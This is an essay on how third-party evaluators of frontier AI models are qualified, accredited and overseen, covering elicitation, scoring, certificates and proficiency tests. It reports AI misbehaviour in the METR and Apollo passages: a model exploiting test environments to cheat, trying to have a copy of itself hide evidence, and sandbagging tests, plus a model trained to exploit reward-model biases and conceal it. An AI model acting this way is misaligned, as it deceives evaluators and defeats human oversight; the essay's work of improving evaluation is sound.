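# Qualifying, accrediting and overseeing third-party evaluators of frontier AI models

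## What evaluators of frontier AI models do and what it means to qualify one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models and do much of the safety testing themselves. Third-party evaluators are organisations and people outside the developer who test a model, for instance for its ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or who check the developer's safety claims. Qualifying an evaluator means deciding, on stated grounds, that it is fit for a defined part of this work. Food laboratories and financial auditors routinely operate under such decisions, but most evaluators of frontier models do not. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a field without uniform rules, in which each evaluator negotiates its own terms with the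 company it assesses.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

People use the word "evaluation" for several jobs. The most familiar is testing a model, which means giving it tasks and judging what it does with them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, describes four methods. In the quickest, the model answers a set of questions, and another language model marks the answers against an expert's rubric. Agent tests give the model software tools and a longer task, such as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, a specialist probes the model in an open-ended way. Human uplift studies measure whether people who use the model do better than people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

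Capability tests of this sort depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, connect it to tools and try to get round its safeguards. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the evaluator did not know how to get the model to do it, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. The institute conceded that its own methods fell far short of what a well-motivated attacker could draw out. A score can also be too high if the evaluator tunes the model on the same tasks used for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart. The result of a capability test therefore depends on who runs it, which is the main reason for qualifying evaluators.

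Evaluators need time as well as skill. The institute planned its testing in tiers. It allowed one to two weeks for automated tests and the report on them, and several weeks for the deepest tier, which included full red teaming and sometimes an uplift study. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. With that much notice, even a skilled evaluator could not finish the deepest tier before release.

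Other tests examine how a model behaves, such as whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure such findings hold outside the test.

An auditor, by contrast, judges a company's practices or claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that model tests alone cannot support a conclusion about a company's safety, because risk comes from the way software, computing hardware and management decisions interact. For instance, a model that the developer uses only in-house can still cause harm, and a thief can steal a model that passed every test. The paper's proposed auditor would therefore also interview staff, read governance records and examine how the company divides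 up its computing power. The result would be graded on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which describes the best of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are, in the paper's view, out of reach for now. Several of the paper's contributors work at evaluation organisations, which would gain from wider auditing, but placing the best current practice at the lowest level does little to promote today's work.

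Certifying a management system is narrower still. The certifier checks that a company has the policies, assigned roles, records and regular reviews that a standard requires, then issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard of this type for AI. The certificate is evidence that the company has an orderly way of finding and handling risks. It does not measure any model, so a company could hold one in good faith even if its newest model writes working attack code.

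Some products mix these jobs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines an accountant's examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Her most important point for qualification is that understanding model behaviour and examining controls and evidence require different expertise, and neither qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs an assurance firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a stake in demand for credentials, but her point seems right and limits her own profession as much as any other. Calling an evaluator qualified is therefore incomplete without saying what they are qualified to assess.

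### Who checks whom

When a dairy tests its own soft cheese for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that is a first-party assessment. When a supermarket sends its own inspector before buying the cheese, that is a second-party assessment. When a laboratory that belongs to neither tests the cheese, that is a third-party assessment. In AI, a developer's published tests of its own model are first-party, a bank's trial of a model before buying it is second-party, and an outside evaluator's assessment is third-party. The dairy normally pays the laboratory, which is still a third party but has an interest in keeping the dairy as a customer, so its independence has to be checked separately.

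The supermarket now has to decide whether to believe the laboratory. Standards bodies use the term "conformity assessment" for showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. They and governments have created several kinds of formal status related to it.

| Status | What it means | In the cheese example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A person is on an official list that the law requires for certain work, usually after light checks of competence | The food authority lists the people who may take official samples |
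| Certification | A third party confirms in writing that a product, management system or person meets a standard | A certifier confirms that the dairy's hygiene system meets a food-safety standard |
| Accreditation | A body above the certifiers and laboratories confirms that one of them is competent for a defined kind of work | An accreditation body examines the laboratory and confirms that it can detect listeria in cheese |
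| Designation or licence | A public authority decides that a named organisation meets set criteria, and can withdraw the decision | The food authority names the laboratory as one whose results it will accept |

In food testing, a laboratory checks the cheese, an accreditation body checks the laboratory, and a public authority decides how much weight the result carries. A qualification covers only certain kinds of test. A laboratory accredited to test for listeria has not shown that it can test for pesticide residues, and an AI evaluator that is good at testing models' hacking ability may know very little biology.

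The analogy is limited because microbiologists agree on what it means for cheese to contain listeria and how to find it, while methods for evaluating AI are less settled. The AI Security Institute thought the science of AI evaluation was too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, told NPR in 2026 that researchers still had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An accreditation body could confirm that an evaluator runs an agreed test properly, but that would not make the test a good one. This is a reason to keep claims about qualified evaluators modest, but a poor reason to skip qualification, because a weak test is even worse when it is run carelessly.

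Frontier AI has had parts of this structure. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then the American government's testing body, chose the company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator that could assess models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two were to write the test criteria together, and developers could decide whether to share their results with governments. Scale AI's main business was supplying training data for AI, so it could still have conflicts of interest despite being officially chosen. Brundage and colleagues want something closer to the cheese arrangement, with an accreditation programme that offers specialist endorsements and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

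### The evaluators

Most of the best-known evaluators are small non-profits, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the usual example. Beth Barnes founded it alone in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop the tests. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR alongside Transluce and Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their users.

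Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which specialises in security tests, the British firm Faculty, and Vals AI, which compares models on professional tasks. Larger consulting and assurance firms, including Accenture, are also entering the field. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to its AI Safety Institute. Academics also do some evaluations.

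The field of third-party evaluation is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for official verification organisations, told NPR that it had a few dozen organisations worldwide. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that four leading developers together employed more than 11,000 people, of whom 373 worked full time on safety. The count comes from public profiles, and three of the four companies called it too low. Even by that count, the developers' combined safety teams are many times the size of METR when Time reported on it.

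*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small evaluators can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they assess. METR takes no fees from developers, but it has told readers that free use of their models, and access to unreleased ones, give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model. A qualification scheme has to take evaluators' limited funds into account, because every examination, security upgrade and inspection costs money that a twenty-person non-profit may not have.

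### Why the question became public in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, few people outside the field asked who was qualified to evaluate a frontier model. Then AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports. Evaluators were partly at fault, and Britain's institute acknowledged errors in its own testing of agents, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*.

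Developers responded by promising more outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Industries have set up their own inspectors before. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded the association that grew into the first TÜV, now known for vehicle and product inspection. That association insured boilers as well as inspecting them, which gave it a financial reason to find defects that a body that only tests does not have.

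On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Under the one-page, voluntary accord, each company agrees to put controls on its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

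Under the accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside party is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is an auditor's question, which a firm could answer from logs and procedures without trying to elicit a dangerous capability from a model. A company with badly designed controls would pass if they ran as designed. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets each signatory choose which kind of scrutiny it gets. As Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai concludes that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour.

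Politics makes the gap harder to fill. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An official who holds that view may treat an evaluator's worry about AI as a bias, though many evaluators would say that worry is why they entered the field.

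Lawmakers have begun to act on the need for competent evaluators. California passed two laws on evaluators in 2026. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for their own trade. Some critics think the discussion starts in the wrong place. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, but a regulator would need competent evaluators too.

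### The decisions, in order

A regulator can write rules for every evaluator, a developer chooses one for a particular job, and a reader must rely on the published report alone. But all three face the same decisions, and the order of those decisions matters.

1. **Skills.** Can this evaluator do this job, on this type of model, in this field of risk? The answer comes first because it shortens the list most. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. A regulator who began by striking out everyone with ties might never learn whom the rule had cost.
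2. **Security.** Can the evaluator protect an unreleased model and the dangerous knowledge that tests may bring out, and can its test environment hold an agent that tries to leave?
3. **Conflicts of interest.** Which shares, past jobs, friendships and contracts rule an evaluator out, and which need only disclosure or a change of staff on the project? In a field of a few dozen organisations, a ban on every tie would leave almost nobody.
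4. **Formal status.** Should the evaluator have to register, hold a certificate or accreditation, or obtain a licence? Someone has to grant that status, fix its scope and have the power to take it away.
5. **Later inspection.** Who looks at the evaluator's work afterwards, and how often? Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the models and the software around them keep changing. An evaluator's competence ages with them: a team that could get the best out of last year's models may miss what this year's can do.

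## The skills needed to evaluate a frontier model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The same data gave 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust. A less skilled evaluator could have published any of them in good faith, so the case is a good guide to the skills the work demands.

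### From the threat model to the finished runs

An evaluation of a dangerous capability starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and by which steps. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research, which could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to control it. Writing a threat model takes knowledge of the subject, and an evaluator who lacks it can measure the wrong thing. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, gave the example of a bioweapons test that covers knowledge of pathogens, where a high score might show only that the model knows general microbiology. The test also has to fit the attacker in the threat model. For an inexperienced attacker, the AI Security Institute advises using prompts that reflect limited experience, perhaps taken from real conversations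 between novices and AI systems.

Evaluators also need tasks that stand in for the threat. METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Since the time horizon is measured in human hours, someone also has to establish how long each task takes skilled people. The AI Security Institute lists the choices involved in such human baselines, including how expert the people are, whether they may use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. If the people are slow, a four-hour task is recorded as an eight-hour task and the model looks more capable than it is.

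A task can also be faulty because a missing file makes it impossible or an answer available online makes it too easy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a capture-the-flag exercise may test puzzle-solving more than real offensive ability. A good programmer could build such an exercise without bugs and still miss this problem, which a professional penetration tester would probably notice.

Elicitation is mostly machine-learning engineering. Much of it concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the session grew. Performance also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use.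 In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have been wrong to call the result the model's limit. OpenAI advises describing such a score as a lower bound.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Evaluators also need skill to decide how to use such help. They can tune a harness to one model, which may bring out its best performance, or use the same harness for all models, which makes their scores comparable. They have to know which approach suits the question they are trying to answer.

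Then someone has to run the agents, often for hours at a time. This takes systems engineers who can fix the model version and settings, log every action and notice when a server has failed. Otherwise, a crash can look like a failure by the model. They also have to control small details, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that repeat tests sometimes reveal surprising sensitivity to minor changes in a prompt. The test environment must also hide the answers from the model. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Evaluators also need security skills to stop an agent from reaching real systems outside the test.

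### Scoring a model that cheats

Scoring is easy when a program can check the result. When a language model marks open-ended answers, the AI Security Institute calibrates the model's marks against those of human experts. Otherwise, the model might give high marks to fluent but wrong answers, and nobody would notice.

Automatic scoring also misses cheating, so someone has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. The reader has to understand the code well enough to tell a clever solution from an exploit. The task instructions also have to be clear, since METR believes that their exact wording can influence how often a model cheats. METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about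 6 after human reviewers found successes that came from exploits.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR could treat the cheating runs in three ways, each requiring an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption behind it |
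|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cheating had nothing to do with how hard the model found the task |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Finding the exploit is as good as doing the task |

All three assumptions are doubtful. The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the exploit, so counting every cheating run as a failure probably gives too low a figure. Discarding those runs may not be neutral either, because if a model cheats most where it is stuck, the evaluator throws away mainly failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

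The statistics explain why this matters so much. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the probability of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses that point, so a few changed scores among them can move *h* a long way. A horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, lies far beyond the longest tasks in the suite and is an extrapolation. Someone with little statistical training might choose 71 hours as a sensible compromise. Yet the interval around it runs from under two working days to more than five working years, which is much wider than the interval around the lowest figure.

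The best way to score an exploit also depends on the threat model, so the engineer who finds it cannot decide the score alone. METR's usual rule makes sense when the concern is automated AI research, because a model that fakes the result of a research task has not done the research. If the concern were hacking, extracting hidden source code would be part of the skill being tested.

Transcripts contain evidence about more than the score. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because such visible problems suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An inexperienced reader would probably take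 a cleaner transcript simply as good news.

The last step is to write the conclusion, and part of the evaluator's job is to say plainly what evidence supports it. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. None of its time-horizon figures was robust, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. The inference is reasonable, and METR was open about it, but the conclusion depends less on METR's own measurement than a reader of the headline might think. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead when the report on it is selective.

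Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, and in none of the samples in the comparison condition. A report that gave only the scores would have been accurate but too reassuring, because it would have left out these signs of suspicion.

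### Three kinds of expertise

Evaluating a frontier model requires machine-learning engineering, subject knowledge and audit method. Engineers build the test harness, elicit the model's capabilities and run the agents. Subject experts explain how harm could happen, and judge whether a test task resembles it and whether the model's answer would really help. These experts are security specialists for a hacking test, or clinicians for a test of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, since clinicians can judge whether a kind answer is also safe.

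Audit method is knowing what counts as evidence, how much of it to examine and what conclusion it supports. For example, nobody can read every line of several hundred long transcripts, so a team has to sample them, including both successes and failures. If it reads only the successes, it will find cheating, which makes scores too high, but miss broken tasks and refusals, which make scores too low. Statistics is part of both engineering and auditing, so an evaluator can easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

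Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes AI evaluation as a new discipline that borrows from software testing, statistics and traditional auditing but cannot be reduced to any of them. That seems right about the work as a whole, but it does not mean each evaluator must master all of it. The Frontier Model Forum says that people who combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity are rare and would need dedicated training. A rule requiring both in one person would leave very few evaluators.

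It is more practical to look for these skills in a team than in one person. *Expected AI Expertise for External Assessors*, guidance from the American security-certification organisation HITRUST, recognises that there may be no single assessor with every attribute on its list and requires the team to have them collectively. But a team with a skilled biologist and a skilled engineer can still fail if neither understands enough of the other's work to question it. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, someone had to see that a coding exploit was also a statistical problem. A team therefore needs at least one senior person who can follow the evidence from the threat model to the conclusion and who is accountable for the result.

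Some evaluations are too broad for one organisation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests pairing the research organisation RAND, which has national-security expertise and can do classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. A consortium can cover more kinds of harm than either member alone, but it also makes responsibility less clear, because each member can assume that another has checked the difficult part. A single team is usually enough to evaluate one dangerous capability, and a consortium makes more sense for judging a model's overall risks.

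### The published criteria

The Frontier Model Forum has published the most detailed account of assessors' skills. It ties them to the type of assessment.

| Type of assessment | Skills the assessor needs | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Replication: running the developer's tests again | AI architectures, the subject, statistics | Coding mistakes, biased scoring, results that depend on small details |
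| Methodology review: examining the test design | Evaluation science and the subject, both in depth | Tests that measure the wrong thing or leave gaps |
| Holistic review: examining the argument from results to safety conclusion | The subject, structured safety arguments, thinking about whole systems | Circular reasoning, selective evidence, unstated assumptions |
| Open-ended assessment: using the assessor's own methods | Elicitation, the subject, evaluation methods, threat modelling | Risks that the developer's own tests overlooked |
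| Adversarial testing: attacking the safeguards | Red teaming and the subject, such as alternative notations for chemicals | Ways round the safeguards |

The separate rows matter because a methodology reviewer, for instance, will not find a coding mistake that appears only when the test runs. The Forum does not say how to establish that an assessor has these skills, and it describes standards for qualification and accreditation as at an early stage. Its members are the companies under evaluation, and they have some interest in keeping the choice of assessor to themselves.

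OpenAI's May 2026 playbook addresses competence through what evaluators report. It asks them to state whether they are estimating a capability, testing safeguards or comparing models, and then to describe the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating, refusals, sandbagging and leaked answers. These are good demands, and a reader who knows the field could use them to spot weak work. But they set no requirements for the people who write the report, and a poor evaluator could provide all the requested information. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour, although METR and Apollo already do some of that work.

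OpenAI also wants capability evaluators to run at least a baseline evaluation of its models through Codex, and it gives them guidance on getting the best performance. This should prevent some falsely low scores, since the developer knows its model well. But an evaluator who can only follow the developer's instructions cannot tell whether a stronger setup exists, so independent skill in eliciting capabilities matters most when the developer would prefer a low score.

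Government choices are the main concern of Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. Their abstract announces nine selection criteria, but the body of the memo numbers eight:

- expertise in the risk
- access to sensitive information and security clearances
- urgency
- incentives to prevent the risk
- access to the model
- cost
- expertise in the method
- how easily others can verify the evaluation

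Only two of these criteria concern skill, and the memo is about who should create evaluations, which may not be the same organisation that runs them. The memo favours government bodies for a test of whether a model gives detailed bioweapon instructions, which would involve extensive access to the model and possibly classified information. It suggests funding several outside groups for a study of whether a model helps people with biological tasks that involve no classified information.

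The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, starts from the range of possible harms. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the guidelines call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for audits that also examine the incentives inside companies. The developers' documents largely leave out these incentives. Evaluators need auditing skills to find out, for example, whether a company rewards managers for releasing a model early, which can happen even if the model passes its tests.

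The Forum, Thurnherr and colleagues and the Center agree that subject expertise must match the risk. OpenAI and the Forum agree that evaluators must document their methods and be frank about limits. The Forum asks for "deep" or "strong" skills and Thurnherr and colleagues for "adequate" expertise, but neither says what would demonstrate it, such as a certain number of completed evaluations or an assigned piece of work. Nor do they or OpenAI set a minimum team, say how recent the experience must be or explain what happens when two experts disagree about a score. Two regulators could therefore apply the same requirements and approve quite different evaluators.

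### Who strict criteria would exclude

If those words were tightened to require every evaluator to employ engineers, subject experts and auditors, many university groups and civil-society organisations would drop out, and the work would go to a few established evaluators and large consultancies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a September paper co-written by Bogen, founder of CDT's AI Governance Lab, warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from newcomers. The paper also noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

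Excluding these groups would also mean losing their knowledge. In March 2026, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and 17 other organisations asked the US standards agency NIST to include civil-rights principles in its guidance on testing language models and to encourage tests for areas such as housing and lending. A fair-housing organisation may well know more about how lenders discriminate than an evaluator who has spent five years running hacking tests. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* recommends that a wide range of groups help write any shared framework of competences.

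Criteria can vary with the task, which is the best reply to the objection. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that asking a model basic biology questions takes much less technical expertise than drawing out a dangerous capability. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, expects automated tests to be among the first that new outside evaluators run, and has written guidance for those who use existing tests. A university group could start with automated tests without hiring a biosecurity team.

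A test that is easy to run supports only a modest claim. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The skill a task needs is also easy to underestimate. Thurnherr and colleagues treat human uplift studies as relatively cheap and not very technical, whereas the institute calls them time-consuming and says they need very careful design and analysis. The institute has run such studies, so its view deserves more weight.

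It would therefore be better to match the criteria to the claim the evaluator wants to make. A group that reports a model's score on a public test should have to show that it ran the test correctly, but one that tells a government that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon should have to show skill in elicitation, biology and handling evidence. A civil-rights organisation with no engineers could still write the tasks and judge the answers in a lending evaluation while a technical partner runs the model, as long as the report identifies who did each part.

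## Testing and certifying an evaluator's competence

Suppose an evaluator claims that it can tell when a coding agent has cheated. A regulator could check this by setting the evaluator's staff an exam, reading its past reports, asking other experts to review its work, or running a proficiency test, in which an organiser would plant exploits in a set of transcripts and count how many the evaluator finds. The proficiency test measures the ability most directly but is the hardest to arrange. The closest examples in frontier AI are a game that Anthropic ran in 2025 and three joint exercises by government institutes, and none was designed to decide who was qualified.

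### What each kind of evidence is worth

An exam shows what one person knew on one day. It costs little and treats all candidates alike, but someone could pass a written exam on how AI agents cheat without ever reading a transcript. Firms can also game certification by naming certificate holders in a bid and then giving the work to someone else.

A track record shows that an evaluator can finish real work, but not what it missed. An evaluator that has reported few problems may have tested safe models or tested badly. An evaluator can also make its record look better by taking easy jobs and publishing only the ones that went well.

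Joint work makes it harder to judge an institute's competence from its record. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the reports of the three joint exercises to identify what each institute did. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, and its staff are among the report's authors, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran those tasks. Canada's institute translated prompts, judged answers and wrote analyses, but the reports don't document it running a model either. Adan and colleagues warn that the reports may omit some work. Even so, a regulator who counted these exercises towards an institute's record would have to ask which part of the work it had done.

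Peer reviewers can judge whether an evaluator's method makes sense and whether its conclusion follows. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on the third such exercise, contains a small error that a reviewer could catch. In the statistical analysis, "Model E" did worse at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, but the summary attributes the decline to "Model F". A careful reader can spot this from the report alone, but would need the transcripts to discover that a test task was broken. Reviewers see only what the evaluator shows them, and in a field of a few dozen organisations, the evaluator may also know which reviewers would be most sympathetic.

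A proficiency test avoids some of these problems because only the organiser knows the answers. But an evaluator can put its best people on the test and give them twice the usual time. It can also learn how a particular organiser tends to plant flaws. The best defence would be to hide the test material among ordinary work. This is possible with transcripts but much harder with a whole frontier model, since the evaluator usually knows which model it is testing.

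### The certificates on sale

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sells a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* describes it as an add-on for working auditors who already hold CISA, the association's main IT-audit credential, or another qualifying one. *ISACA AAIA*, by the training vendor Check Point, lists the format as 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes. The pass mark is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800, and an outsider cannot tell from that score what share of the questions a candidate got right.

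The syllabus in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* has three parts. The last column compares them with the work of evaluating a frontier model.

| Part of the exam | Share | Examples of topics | What a model evaluator also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operations | 46% | Data management, development methods, change management, testing techniques, incident response | Building a harness, running agents safely, eliciting a model's best performance |
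| AI governance and risk | 33% | Policies, risk management, privacy, regulation | A threat model for a particular harm, and knowledge of that subject |
| Auditing tools and techniques | 21% | Planning, sampling, collecting evidence, reporting | Finding exploits in transcripts, and working out how far they change a score |

Testing techniques are one of seven topics under AI operations. If ISACA weighted those topics equally, about six of the exam's 90 questions would cover testing. ISACA also lists 23 skills, most of which concern a company's programmes and controls, such as those for privacy, user access and incidents. The skill closest to model evaluation is judging whether algorithms and models fit business objectives, policies and procedures. The list does not mention elicitation, agents or transcripts.

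The certificate covers the design and effectiveness of AI controls, so a holder should be well prepared to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, which is the main question in the White House accord. But the holder may not know how to test whether a model can write attack code. A regulator could reasonably accept the certificate as evidence of audit method and ask for other evidence of engineering and subject knowledge.

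Other certificates are no easier to rely on. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions an AI governance certificate from the IAPP, a privacy association, and a BCS certificate in the "ethical build" of AI. It accepts that existing training may teach some of what an AI auditor needs, but finds the quality of the certificates hard to judge. At the time, none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train their auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. A regulator should be cautious about relying on these courses if the firms that hire auditors do not.

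### A blind search for a hidden objective

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, designed by Marks and colleagues, asked people to find a hidden objective that the organisers had given a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a red team trained the model. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. Reward models have biases that lead them to give some answers high scores for bad reasons. The red team taught its model to exploit known biases of this kind and then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

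Other teams, who had not been told the objective, then tried to find it. Between them, they could question the model and watch its behaviour, use tools that examine its internal workings, or search its training data. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

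That result is encouraging for skilled people with good access, but less so for outside evaluators. The UK government found that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies worry about sharing confidential material such as training data. Many evaluators are therefore closer to the position of the team that failed. Only one team worked without the data, so the game cannot show how much of its failure was due to access and how much to skill. To compare evaluators fairly, an organiser would have to give them all the same access, preferably the access they would have in a real job.

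The game also had only one hidden objective. *AuditBench* extends the approach to a range of models with different hidden behaviours and training methods, to compare auditing tools. A qualification scheme could use a similar collection of models to compare teams. It would have to keep the models and answers secret, or teams would practise on them.

### How many planted flaws are enough

Suppose that a regulator wants 95% confidence that an evaluator finds at least 90% of a certain kind of flaw. The organiser plants *n* flaws and the evaluator finds them all. If the evaluator's true success rate were only 90%, the chance of this perfect result would be 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. The regulator needs that chance to be below 5%:

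$$0.9^{28} \approx 0.052, \qquad 0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

A test with 28 flaws is slightly too small, so the evaluator has to find 29 out of 29. If the rules allow one miss, it has to find 45 out of 46. By the same standard, a team that found the single objective in Anthropic's game has shown only that it finds at least 5% of such objectives.

Good evaluators would also often fail the 29-flaw test. An evaluator that finds 95% of flaws on average has only a 23% chance of a perfect score, and even one that finds 99% would fail about a quarter of the time. A fail is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, and a regulator that excluded every evaluator that missed one flaw would lose many of those it wants.

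Retakes create the opposite problem. An evaluator with a true rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 21% chance of passing at least one of five attempts if each uses new flaws. If it reports only the pass, nobody can tell how many attempts it took. The organiser should therefore register every attempt before it starts and publish the failures too.

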